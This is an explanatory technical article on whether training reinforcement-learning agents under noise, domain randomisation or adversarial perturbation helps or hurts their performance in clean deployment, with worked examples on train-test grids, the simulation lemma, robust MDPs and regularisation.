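# Does training under perturbed conditions make AI agent policies transfer better to clean deployment?

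## What the question asks and how it is tested

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what it does, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward.

Developers usually train AI agents in a simulator and then deploy them elsewhere, where conditions are never quite the same. One common precaution is to perturb the training by blurring the agent's sensors, varying the friction of the floor, or having a second program interfere with the agent. Developers expect a policy learned under these conditions to work easily in clean ones. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to the opposite practice, clean training for noisy deployment, by showing that agents trained without noise can outperform noise-trained agents in the noisy environment.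 The field's rule of thumb, as co-author Spandan Madan described it in MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*, is to match the training conditions to those of deployment as closely as possible. Results about clean training for noisy deployment do not settle whether perturbed training helps in clean deployment.

### The Markov decision process

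Researchers describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a transition function, a reward and a discount. A textbook chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. Its actions are searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one and, when the battery is low, going home to recharge.

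The transition function gives the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. If the robot searches on a low battery, the battery stays low with probability β and runs flat with probability 1 − β, in which case someone has to rescue the robot. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps ahead by γ^(k−1). At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

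A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes, usually a trained neural network or a table. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. An episode is one run of the task, such as one game. Because the return varies by chance between episodes, experimenters compare policies by their average return over many episodes, often called average reward or score.

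The best policy depends on the transition function. Suppose a safe search yields two cans. Searching on a low battery then earns 2β − 3(1 − β) on average, which is 1.5 when β is 0.9 and −0.5 when β is 0.5, so recharging is better when β is 0.5. A robot trained in the harsher office will also recharge in the easier one, and may miss cans there.

### Where perturbation enters

A perturbation is a deliberate change to some part of this loop. The clean environment, which many papers call "nominal", is the task without perturbations. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test tasks for robust reinforcement learning, sorts perturbations by where they enter the loop.

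A change to the observation alters what the agent sees but not the world itself. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the experimenter can add random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 to the observed state. A change to the action alters what the agent does, as when a joint applies a slightly different force from the one the policy chose. A change to the transition function alters how the world responds, as when a simulated robot's torso grows from 0.3 to 0.5 units in length. Bono and colleagues change the transition function directly by adding a random number to each entry in the table of transition probabilities and rescaling the entries so that they again sum to 1. A ghost in Pac-Man may then jump to a square it could not otherwise reach.

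Noise in the reward, by contrast, can affect the agent only during training, because a finished policy does not take the reward as an input. If the noise averages to zero, enough experience will cancel it out. Biased noise is worse. If the robot's counter misses one can in ten, for example, searching looks less worthwhile relative to the fixed penalty for a rescue, and the robot learns a slightly different task. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) criticises earlier methods for leaving out biased noise.

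A language-model agent, a program built around a text-producing neural network, reads a written request and carries it out by calling software tools. The request describes what earns the reward, and the experimenter can perturb that description, for instance by leaving the travel date out of a request to book a flight. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) matches the perturbations of such agents to those of robots. Noisy text corresponds to sensor noise, temporary tool failures to faulty motors or wrong physics, and irrelevant extra tools to clutter on the table.

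### How the experimenter chooses the perturbation

Random noise comes from a fixed distribution, regardless of what hurts the agent. An example is the HalfCheetah noise above, which is drawn again at every step.

Domain randomisation samples the environment's physical parameters from a wide range before each training episode. *Injection Optimization at Particle Accelerators via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the procedure, in which the sampled parameters set the dynamics for the whole episode. A robot arm might lift a half-kilogram block throughout one episode and a one-kilogram block throughout the next. The range is meant to be wide enough that the real environment is effectively another sample from it.

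Because the parameters stay fixed within an episode, an agent with memory can infer the block's weight from its first few steps and adjust its grip. An agent without memory has to use the same compromise grip for light and heavy blocks, unless its current observation reveals the weight. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) allows for memory by defining a policy as a rule that chooses actions based on the whole history of the episode. The best such policy is the one with the highest average return over the chosen distribution of environments.

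An adversarial perturbation is one chosen to lower the agent's reward, within a limit on its size. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write the limit for observations as ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε. The adversary may replace the true observation x with any x′ within a distance ε of it, and looks for the one that most changes the policy's output. Random noise of size ε seldom points in the worst direction, so an adversarial perturbation can be a much harsher test than random noise under the same limit. An adversary can also act on the world. In one *Robust Gymnasium* task, a second robot arm obstructs the first as it tries to open a door.

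### The train-test grid

Suppose a developer trains two agents that differ only in whether noise was present in training, then tests each with and without the noise. A train-test grid shows the average rewards, with training conditions as rows and test conditions as columns. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Tested clean | Tested noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained agent | 100 | 60 |
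| Perturbed-trained agent | 90 | 75 |

Only a comparison within a column, where the test is the same and the agents differ, shows the effect of the training. In the clean column, the perturbed-trained agent scores 90, below the other agent's 100. The lower row shows that the perturbed-trained agent scores 90 without noise and 75 with it, but this difference isn't evidence of good transfer, because the noisy environment is harder for both agents and any competent policy would probably score higher without the noise.

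That difference of 10 is the clean cost, the reward a perturbed-trained agent loses in the clean environment relative to a clean-trained agent with the same training budget. In the noisy column, the clean-trained agent loses 75 − 60 = 15 relative to the perturbed-trained agent. The indoor-training effect occurs when this second loss is negative.

The asymmetry is the difference between the two losses, 15 − 10 = 5. It is positive when the clean-trained agent loses more in noisy conditions than the perturbed-trained agent loses in clean ones. The perturbed-trained agent is then ahead over a deployment that is noisy half of the time, since its row adds up to 165 and the other row to 160. If a share p of the deployment is noisy, the perturbed-trained agent's advantage is 15p − 10(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 0.4. In a deployment that is always clean, p is zero and the perturbed-trained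 agent is behind by 10. A positive asymmetry is therefore not evidence that perturbed training prepares an agent better for clean deployment.

Experimenters use the clean-trained agent as a stand-in for the optimal policy, which they can rarely compute. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* measures a policy's shortfall against the optimal policy for the real world, which no agent can beat on average. A perturbed-trained agent can outperform a clean-trained one in clean conditions, but only if the clean-trained agent falls short of the optimum.

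Some experimental designs test agents only under perturbation. Bono and colleagues compare an agent trained and tested in the same noise with an agent trained clean and tested in that noise. Gu and colleagues define two evaluation settings, one with perturbation in both training and testing and one with perturbation in testing alone. Both designs would need additional tests without perturbation to measure how much, if at all, perturbed training lowers clean performance.

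### Three claims and the comparison each one needs

People who recommend perturbed training may mean that the resulting agent does well in the clean environment. Testing this requires the agent's score there and an outside standard, such as the score the job requires, but not a clean-trained agent for comparison. A score of 90 is much more impressive if random actions earn 5 than if they earn 85. For this reason, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends running a random policy, or one with privileged information, alongside the agents under study.

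A stronger claim is that an agent trained under perturbed conditions does better in the clean environment than an agent trained there. This claim can be tested only with the scores in the clean column. In the invented grid it is false, although the modest claim may well be true.

Testing whether perturbed training protects against conditions neither agent has met requires another column in the grid for a held-out shift, which is a test condition of a kind or strength absent from training. For agents trained with sensor noise of standard deviation 0.1, noise of 0.15 would be a held-out strength, and a longer torso would be a held-out kind. The 75 against 60 in the grid is not evidence of this protection, because the perturbed-trained agent was trained on exactly that noise. If both agents scored 50 on a slippery floor, the perturbed training would have protected against noise but not against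 slipperiness.

### What makes the comparison fair

A clean cost of 10 is informative only if the two agents had the same chance to learn, which requires, first of all, the same training budget. Patterson and colleagues advise counting that budget in interaction steps rather than episodes. In their example, one learner spends 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode while another reaches the goal in 100, so after one episode each they have had very different amounts of practice. Perturbation makes this mismatch worse because it changes how long episodes last. A walking robot, for instance, gets fewer interaction steps per episode if noise keeps knocking it over.

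Equal training budgets can still give misleading results if they are too short. Josifovski, Auddy and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Domain Randomization*, warn that randomising many parameters at once makes the task harder and may leave the agent with a sub-optimal policy. Some of the 10 points lost might then reflect unfinished learning, and further training would recover them. Patterson and colleagues note that shortening experiments on Atari video games, a common benchmark, dramatically changes which algorithms perform best. A learning curve still rising at the end of training is a sign that the loss in clean performance has not settled.

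Results also vary by chance. Each training run starts from a random seed, a number that fixes the network's initial weights and the random events of the run, and the same method can produce good and bad agents from different seeds. If nine of ten agents trained under perturbation score 100 and one scores 0, their average is 90, so a single failed run could account for the whole loss in clean performance in the grid. Small samples can also miss such failures. If one run in twenty fails, ten runs will contain no failure about 60 per cent of the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes how ten runs of one algorithm, split into two groups of five, can look like two different algorithms. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and say that even thirty can be too few when the scores are badly skewed. They also recommend comparing agents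 seed by seed, which removes the variation that both agents share.

Tuning can also bias the comparison. The experimenter sets quantities such as the learning rate before training begins, and a value that suits the clean task may suit the noisy one badly. Tuning only for the clean task therefore exaggerates how much clean performance is lost by training with noise. The bias can run the other way when someone promoting a new method of perturbed training tunes it carefully but takes the clean-trained agent's settings from a default file. Patterson and colleagues ask, at a minimum, that every method get the same number of settings to try, since scores vary by chance and the best of a hundred will tend to beat the best of ten even if the methods are equally good. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) adds that the seeds used for tuning should not supply the final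 scores. The choice of target matters too, because an experimenter who keeps the settings that score best on the noisy task may discard others that would have done better in the clean test.

Finally, "perturbed training" often includes much clean training. A developer may perturb only half the episodes or, in a variant of domain randomisation that *AgentRobustBench* describes, start with a narrow range of conditions and widen it as the agent improves. The range may also include the clean environment or something very close to it. An agent trained in these ways has practised on the clean task, so if it loses little performance in the clean test, that may be due more to this practice than to the perturbation. But an agent that uses half of a fixed training budget on perturbed episodes has only half as many clean ones to learn from, which could increase the loss. Experimenters can separate the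 two effects by reporting the share of clean episodes and comparing the mixed-trained agent with one trained only on the same number of clean episodes. If the mixed-trained agent does better in the clean test, the perturbed episodes improved its clean performance.

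## What theory says a perturbed-trained policy loses

No policy can outperform the optimal clean policy in the clean environment, so a perturbed-trained agent can do better than a clean-trained one there only if clean training did not reach that optimum. Perturbation could then help by discouraging policies that rely on chance features of the training runs, or by taking the agent to states it would otherwise rarely visit.

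Likewise, an agent that has found the best policy for a noisy environment cannot do worse there than a clean-trained agent. The indoor-training effect that Bono and colleagues reported must therefore come from training in noise that failed to find the best policy for it. Theorists mostly set such failures aside by assuming that each agent finds the best policy for the environment it trains in. They then work out how far the noise-trained agent can fall behind the clean-trained one in the clean environment.

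### A short route beside a cliff

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step, with no discounting. A short route takes four steps along the edge of a cliff, and a safe route takes eight steps well away from it. In the clean environment the agent never slips, so the short route yields a total reward of 10 − 4 = 6 and the safe route yields 10 − 8 = 2. In the noisy environment, each step beside the cliff has a probability p of ending in a fall, which subtracts 20 and ends the episode.

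The agent completes the short route with probability (1 − p)⁴. It always pays for the first step, but pays for each later step only if it has not yet fallen. The short route is therefore worth

10(1 − p)⁴ − 20[1 − (1 − p)⁴] − [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + (1 − p)³].

At p = 0.05, an agent on the short route reaches the goal with probability 0.815, so the goal adds 8.15 to its average return. Falls and steps each subtract 3.71 on average, which leaves 0.73. The safe route returns 2 with or without noise, so an agent trained in this noise takes it and earns 4 less than it could in the clean environment. The clean-trained agent keeps to the short route and earns about 1.3 less than it could in the noise.

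| Slip probability p | Value of short route | Value of safe route | Clean cost of noisy training | Clean-trained agent's loss in the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 2 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 0.10 | −3.8 | 2 | 4 | 5.8 |
| 0.20 | −10.7 | 2 | 4 | 12.7 |

When the slip probability p is below about 0.037, the short route is better even with noise, so both agents take it and neither loses anything. Just above that threshold, the noise-trained agent switches to the other route and its loss in the clean environment jumps to 4. It stays at 4 as p rises because there are only two routes. The clean-trained agent's loss under noise starts near zero and grows with p, passing 4 at about p = 0.079. The asymmetry is therefore negative between the two thresholds (1.3 − 4 = −2.7 at p = 0.05) and positive above the second (12.7 − 4 = 8.7 at p = 0.2).

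The penalty for a fall matters as much as the noise level. If p stays at 0.05 and the penalty drops from 20 to 10, the short route is worth 2.6 in the noise, so both agents take it. If the penalty rises to 40, the short route is worth −3.0 in the noise, and the clean-trained agent loses 5.0 there, more than the 4 that the noise-trained agent loses in the clean environment. So neither direction of transfer is safer in general, even in a task this small.

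With the penalty for a fall back at 20, the noise-trained agent does better overall than the clean-trained agent in a mixed deployment if more than 76 per cent of the deployment is noisy at p = 0.05, or more than 24 per cent at p = 0.2.

### The simulation lemma

For tasks too large to work out by hand, theorists bound the loss using the distance between the two environments. The standard tool is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). It limits how much a single policy's return can differ between two environments with similar transition functions. Kearns and Singh gave only the order of magnitude of the accuracy required. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states the later version with an exact constant.

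Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let the rewards be the same in both environments. For each state, add up the absolute differences between the probabilities of the next states in the two environments, and let ε be an upper limit on this sum for every state and policy. A slip probability of 0.05, for example, takes 0.05 from one next state and gives it to another, so ε is 0.1. If V is a policy's return in one environment and V̂ its return in the other, then from any starting state

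|V − V̂| ≤ γε / [2(1 − γ)²].

To prove this, let D be the largest gap between V and V̂ over all starting states. The gap at any state has two parts. The first arises because the two environments lead to different next states. Subtracting the same constant from every value doesn't change this part, because both sets of next-state probabilities add up to 1. All values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so subtracting the midpoint puts them within 1/[2(1 − γ)] of zero, and the first part is at most γε/[2(1 − γ)]. The second part arises after the next step, where the two returns can again differ by up to D, which discounting reduces to γD. Hence D ≤ γε/[2(1 − γ)] + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma.

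With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.09/0.02 = 4.5, when the largest possible return is 10. With γ = 0.99 it is 495, when the largest possible return is 100, so it rules nothing out. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to the step-by-step argument, which lets the environments drift apart by a fresh ε at every step, even after the total drift exceeds all the probability there is. They follow instead the overlap between the two distributions over states, which keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of its size at each step. Their bound is

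1/(1 − γ) − 1/[1 − γ(1 − ε/2)],

or about 3.1 at γ = 0.9 and 83 at γ = 0.99.

They also show that no smaller bound can hold in general, using a pair of environments that reaches it exactly. In one, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the other, it leaves that state with probability ε/2 at each step and gets no reward afterwards. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the returns are 10 and 6.9. Yet the agent has no decision to make in either environment, so it loses nothing by training in the wrong one. A policy's clean and noisy returns can therefore differ greatly without any transfer loss.

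Bounding the transfer loss takes one more step. Let π be the best policy for the clean environment and σ the best for the noisy one, with V for clean returns and V̂ for noisy ones. The clean cost of σ is

V(π) − V(σ) = [V(π) − V̂(π)] + [V̂(π) − V̂(σ)] + [V̂(σ) − V(σ)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because σ is the best policy in the noisy environment. Each outer bracket compares one policy across the two environments, so the lemma applies to it. In the clean environment, σ therefore loses at most twice the bound, or about 6.2 for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the same three brackets to bound the loss of a policy that is optimal in an inaccurate simulator.

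The distance ε is the same in both directions, so the clean-trained agent's loss in the noise also has an upper limit of 6.2. The actual losses can differ. On the cliff, they are 4 and 1.3 at one noise level, and 4 and 12.7 at another. A developer can use the lemma to rule out large losses when the perturbation is slight and the task is short, but not to decide which direction of transfer is safer.

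### Planning for the worst case

In the cliff example the designer knew the slip probability. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, point out that optimal policies may be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which in many practical problems nobody can estimate accurately. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition function with a set 𝒫 of possible ones, the uncertainty set, and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

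max over policies π of [min over P in 𝒫 of the average return of π under P].

*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) describes finding a robust policy as a game. The decision maker chooses a policy, and an adversary observes it and then chooses the transition function that gives it the lowest reward. Adversarial training approximates the same game with a learning agent and a learned or computed attack.

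If the clean environment belongs to the uncertainty set, the robust policy earns at least its worst-case return there, but this guarantee does not limit how much better a clean-trained agent could do. Suppose the slip probability beside the cliff could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The robust policy takes the safe route, which guarantees a return of 2, and gives up 4 if the ground is dry. It would take this route even if slippery ground were extremely rare, because the objective does not weight environments by their probability.

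To find such a policy, the designer solves the robust Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of a state equal to the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. The robust version adds a minimum over the possible next-state probabilities:

V(s) = max over a of {min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]}.

The action is a, the next state is s′, and 𝒫(s, a) is the set of probability distributions over s′ that the designer considers possible after action a in state s. A computer can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each application multiplies the error by at most γ.

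The equation finds the worst case separately for each state and action. This is correct only if those separate choices combine into a transition function in the uncertainty set. Sets with this property are called "rectangular", by analogy with a rectangle, which contains every combination of permitted width and height. Iyengar calls the property a form of independence, since the adversary's choice in one state does not limit its later choices, and warns that such an adversary is not always an appropriate model. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) also covers a weaker version, in which the adversary chooses separately for each state but makes one joint choice for all the actions available there.

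Rectangular sets make policies over-cautious because they include combinations of bad conditions that cannot occur together. Suppose the wind by the cliff is either east, west or absent, and does not change during the walk. An east wind gives each of the first two steps a slip probability of 0.05, and a west wind does the same to the last two. The short route is then worth 3.3 in an east wind and 3.1 in a west wind, so it beats the safe route in all three conditions. Because a rectangular set treats each step separately, it also includes an east wind on the first two steps followed by a west wind on the last two. The short route is worth only 0.7 under that combination, so the robust policy takes the safe route. This choice gives up at least 1.1 in every condition that can occur, and 4 when there is no wind.

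In a more extreme example from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other always leads to nothing, but the agent does not know which is which. With γ = 0.9, an agent without memory can do no better than toss a coin each time, for a worst-case return of 2.4. An agent with memory tries one action, sees the result and chooses correctly from then on, for a return of 4.3. If the adversary can instead set each action's outcome separately, it can make both lead to nothing. Every policy then has a worst-case return of zero, so the designer has no basis for choosing between them.

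Designers accept rectangular sets mainly because the alternatives are hard to compute. Grand-Clément proves that, for a general set, finding the worst-case return of even one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every such problem in reasonable time. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) states that the sets that make the best statistical use of limited data are often not rectangular. Some non-rectangular sets can be solved with a Bellman-type equation, but according to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), they do not give a genuinely different assessment of a policy's performance.

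The shape of the set within each state matters too. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, the conference version of their article, Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that giving each transition probability its own interval can lead to very conservative policies. They instead limit how far the whole next-state distribution may depart from the estimated one, which adds almost no computation. They also let the adversary choose new probabilities at every step, even where the real ones are fixed but unknown, because the fixed case seems hard to solve. They prove that, for their rectangular sets, this does not change the worst-case value of an infinite-horizon discounted task.

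A policy can become so cautious that it abandons its task. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compute the ordinary and robust solutions for a small grid with a rewarded goal in one corner and squares that end the episode with a penalty. With a rather large uncertainty set, the robust policy avoids the path to the goal altogether. They propose weakening attacks wherever they would leave too little of the reward attainable.

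Over-caution does not always lower clean performance, though. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) compares an uncertainty set that is rectangular by state with one in which a few shared factors drive all the transitions, using the same budget of uncertainty for both. The rectangular set produced more pessimistic estimates of worst-case reward, but the robust policies computed from the two sets performed comparably in the clean environment. This compares two degrees of caution, so it does not establish that caution itself caused no loss in clean performance.

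### Hidden events at the wrong frequency

Training can also make a policy too cautious without a worst-case objective, by making rare events common. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car and icy roads. Ice is rare and hard to see in advance. A curriculum, a training scheme that selects situations for the agent to practise, might well favour icy roads because they are difficult. The car may then learn to drive slowly in fair weather, as if ice were common.

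The bias arises from how an agent weighs what it cannot see. Let θ stand for the hidden condition, ice or no ice, and τ for everything the agent has observed so far. The value of a policy after τ is an average over the possible conditions, in which each has the weight

P(θ | τ) ∝ P(θ) × P(τ | θ).

P(θ) is how often condition θ occurs, and P(τ | θ) is the probability of the observations τ under that condition. A curriculum that shows more ice raises P(ice) but does not change P(τ | θ). If the agent can tell for certain from its observations whether there is ice, the change has no effect, because one condition has all the weight regardless of its frequency. If it cannot, the weights shift and a different policy may be best. Jiang and colleagues also require that every situation in deployment occur in training, since otherwise the agent may never learn what to do there.

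What a policy trained under perturbation loses in clean conditions therefore depends on whether the agent can recognise them. In the cliff example with a slip probability of 0.2, suppose the ground is slippery in half the training episodes and in one deployment episode in ten. An agent that can see the state of the ground learns to take the short route when it is dry, and loses nothing. An agent that cannot see it averages the short route's returns of 6 on dry ground and −10.7 on slippery ground, values the route at −2.3, and takes the safe one. In deployment the short route would return 4.3 on average, 2.3 more than the safe route.

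A small change in how often a situation occurs during training can make a policy worse in deployment. In one task that Jiang and colleagues use, the agent walks through a series of rooms and then chooses between an apple and a banana, only one of which is correct. The reward is 3 for a correct apple and 10 for a correct banana. If the apple is correct 70 per cent of the time in deployment, always choosing it gives an average reward of 2.1, while always choosing the banana gives 3.0. The apple becomes the better choice once it is correct more than 10/13, or about 77 per cent, of the time. A curriculum in which the apple is correct 80 per cent of the time would therefore teach the agent to choose it, reducing the agent's average reward in deployment from 3.0 to 2.1.

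The simplest correction is to let the curriculum choose everything except the hidden condition, which the trainer draws at its real frequency. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding, but it again gives the agent little practice with rare events. Their method, SAMPLR, keeps the difficult situations but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step, it works out how likely each hidden condition would be in deployment, given what the agent has observed. It draws a condition from those probabilities, simulates the agent's action under it, and updates the policy with the resulting reward and next state. An agent driving on a track that the curriculum has covered in ice practises recovering from skids, while its estimate of what lies ahead reflects the real frequency of ice. The trainer needs to know that frequency and have a simulator that can restart from any state.

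Jiang and colleagues tested this in a racing game with invisible ice. In their deployment conditions, about 6 per cent of the track was icy on average, which is close to a clean environment. Over ten training runs, SAMPLR agents scored an average of 616, naively grounded agents 618, and agents from the uncorrected curriculum 543. With ice on 40 per cent of the track, the scores were 195, 75 and 43. Correcting the frequencies therefore preserved performance in mild conditions, and practice on ice improved it in harsh ones. However, the uncorrected curriculum included less ice than the other methods did, because it favoured tracks where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score, and more points are at stake on dry tracks. Excess caution therefore doesn't explain those agents' low scores. The experiment is evidence that wrong frequencies do harm, but not that too much ice was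 the cause. SAMPLR also had ideal conditions, since it was given the exact frequency of ice and a second simulator that reproduced the game perfectly.

Training on levels at their real frequencies does not guarantee a good policy either. In the fruit task, agents trained only on the real distribution levelled off at a return of about 1.0, although always choosing the banana would have earned 3.0. The levels had up to eight rooms with locked doors, and the agents struggled to reach the fruit without a curriculum that built up from fewer rooms.

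## Ways perturbation can help a learner that falls short of the optimum

The agents in the fruit task levelled off well below the best possible return, and most trained agents fall short in some way. They may have too little data, never practise in states that matter in deployment, or have learned only one way of doing the task. Such agents can still improve in the clean environment, and perturbation may help them do so. But it can also make learning harder, so its net effect depends on the learner as well as the task.

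### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

A learner with few examples tends to overfit, meaning that it fits their random quirks as well as the underlying pattern. Regularisation is any change to training that makes the learner fit its examples less closely so that it does better on new ones. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding small random noise to a neural network's inputs during training has this effect, and that it is equivalent to a specific kind of regularisation, called Tikhonov regularisation.

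Take a network that turns an input x into an output y(x), and that learns to match a target t by minimising the average of ½(y(x) − t)². Add to each input a small random number ξ with mean zero and variance η². The output becomes approximately

y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + ξy′(x) + ½ξ²y″(x).

Averaging the squared error over the noise removes the terms that are linear in ξ and leaves

½(y − t)² + ½η²[y′² + (y − t)y″].

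Where the error is at its minimum, the network's output for each input is close to the average target for that input, so the term (y − t)y″ averages to nearly zero. This leaves the ordinary error plus ½η²y′², a penalty on how steeply the output changes with the input. For an agent whose input is a sensor reading, this penalty favours policies that respond little to small changes in the reading.

Bishop assumed small noise, a large data set and a network flexible enough to fit the average targets. He also assumed fixed targets, but a reinforcement learner's targets change because its actions affect what it observes next. His result therefore suggests how sensor noise affects a policy but does not prove it.

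A straight-line model, y = wx, shows when the penalty helps. Suppose the true slope is 1, the inputs have a mean square of 1, and each target contains a random error with variance 1. Training with input noise of variance 0.1 multiplies the fitted slope by 1/1.1, or 0.91. With n examples, the mean squared error of the slope is 1/n without noise and 0.0083 + 0.826/n with it. With five examples, the error is 0.200 without noise and 0.174 with it, so the noise helps even though the model will be used on clean inputs. With a hundred examples, the error is 0.010 without noise and 0.017 with it, so the noise hurts. The two errors are equal at 21 examples.

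### Blurred transitions and short-sighted planning

Scarce data causes a similar problem for an agent that estimates the transition function from experience and then plans as if the estimate were correct. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) found that such an agent can do better by planning with a lower discount than the one used to score it. They explain that a lower discount leaves fewer policies that could be optimal. At a discount of zero, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in each state can be optimal (barring ties), whatever the transition function is. As the discount approaches 1, almost any policy is optimal under some transition function. With more candidates, an accident in the data is more likely to make a bad policy look best.

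Let γ* be the true discount, γ the planning discount and R the largest reward. If the agent knows the rewards and has n observations of each action in each state, then with probability at least 1 − δ its loss is at most

R(γ* − γ) / [(1 − γ*)(1 − γ)] + 2R/(1 − γ)² × √[ln(2SAΠ/δ) / (2n)].

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount γ. The first term bounds the loss from planning over too short a horizon and disappears when γ = γ*. The second bounds the loss from an inaccurate model. It grows with γ and shrinks as n grows, so the planning discount that minimises the bound rises with the amount of data.

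To test this, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues drew 1,000 random tasks with ten states and two actions. For each task they generated 1,000 data sets at each of several sizes, from 5 to 50 episodes of ten steps. The true discount was 0.99, and the loss typically fell and then rose as the planning discount increased. The best planning discount increased with the amount of data, as predicted, but still averaged far below 0.99 at 50 episodes.

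Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, connect this result to perturbation. Suppose that at every step there is a probability ε that the agent's action has no effect and the agent jumps to a random state, drawn from a distribution U that is the same for every state and action. The transition function T becomes (1 − ε)T + εU, and the value of action a in state s is

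Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ [(1 − ε)T(s′ | s, a) + εU(s′)] V(s′)

= r(s, a) + γ(1 − ε) Σ T(s′ | s, a)V(s′) + c,

where c = γε Σ U(s′)V(s′).

Because U depends on neither s nor a, c is the same for every state and action. Adding a constant to every reward in a task without a fixed end changes all values equally, so it doesn't affect which action is best. Without c, the equation is the Bellman equation for the original transition function with a discount of γ(1 − ε). The best policy for the task with random jumps is therefore also the best policy for the clean task with a lower discount.

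With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the lower discount is 0.891. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 ten steps later. At a discount of 0.99, the later reward is worth 1.81, so the agent should wait. At 0.891 it is worth 0.63, so an agent trained with random jumps takes the 1 and gives up 0.81 in the clean environment. This happens when the agent knows the transition function exactly. When it has to estimate the function from a few episodes, the lower discount can raise its clean return, for the reason Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues gave.

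The theorem covers only discrete states and only jumps that do not depend on the state or action. It does not cover the slips beside the cliff, which are dangerous only in some places, or the transition noise of Bono and colleagues, which differs from one table entry to the next. It also does not cover noise in the agent's actions, though such noise may work in a similar way. According to *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021), planning on the assumption that some actions will be random also restricts which policies can be optimal.

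Rathnam and colleagues calculate the amount of blur, ε, that minimises the squared error of the estimated transition probabilities when U is uniform. It is K/(K + n), where n is the number of observations of that state and action, and K is larger the more random the true transition is. If an action leads to five of ten states with equal probability, K is 8, so the best ε is 0.62 after 5 observations and 0.14 after 50. If the action always leads to the same state, K is zero and any blur makes the estimate worse. Rathnam and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate transition function doesn't guarantee a good policy, since some errors affect the agent's choices more than others.

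The formula also shows a weakness of uniform perturbation. Lowering the discount corresponds to using the same ε everywhere, so it blurs transitions the agent has seen hundreds of times as much as those it has seen twice. In three small test tasks with uneven data, a method that blurred well-observed transitions less had a smaller loss than lowering the discount. In a simulator of cancer treatment, the two performed about equally well. Adding the same noise throughout a simulator may cause the same problem.

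### Worst-case training as regularisation

Planning for the worst case can have a regularising effect as well. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, proved that, for certain uncertainty sets, a policy's worst-case return equals its return in the clean model minus a penalty. Take a single state with a list of rewards r, one for each action, and a policy that chooses the actions with probabilities π. An adversary may change the list by any amount whose length (the square root of the sum of squares) is at most α. The most damaging change lowers each reward in proportion to how often the policy chooses that action, which leaves

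π·r − α‖π‖.

The length ‖π‖ is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.71 for an even mix of two actions. If the rewards are 1 and 0.9 and α is 0.5, the worst-case value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for always taking the better action and 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60 for the even mix. A robust learner therefore mixes the two actions, which lowers its reward in the clean environment by about 0.05.

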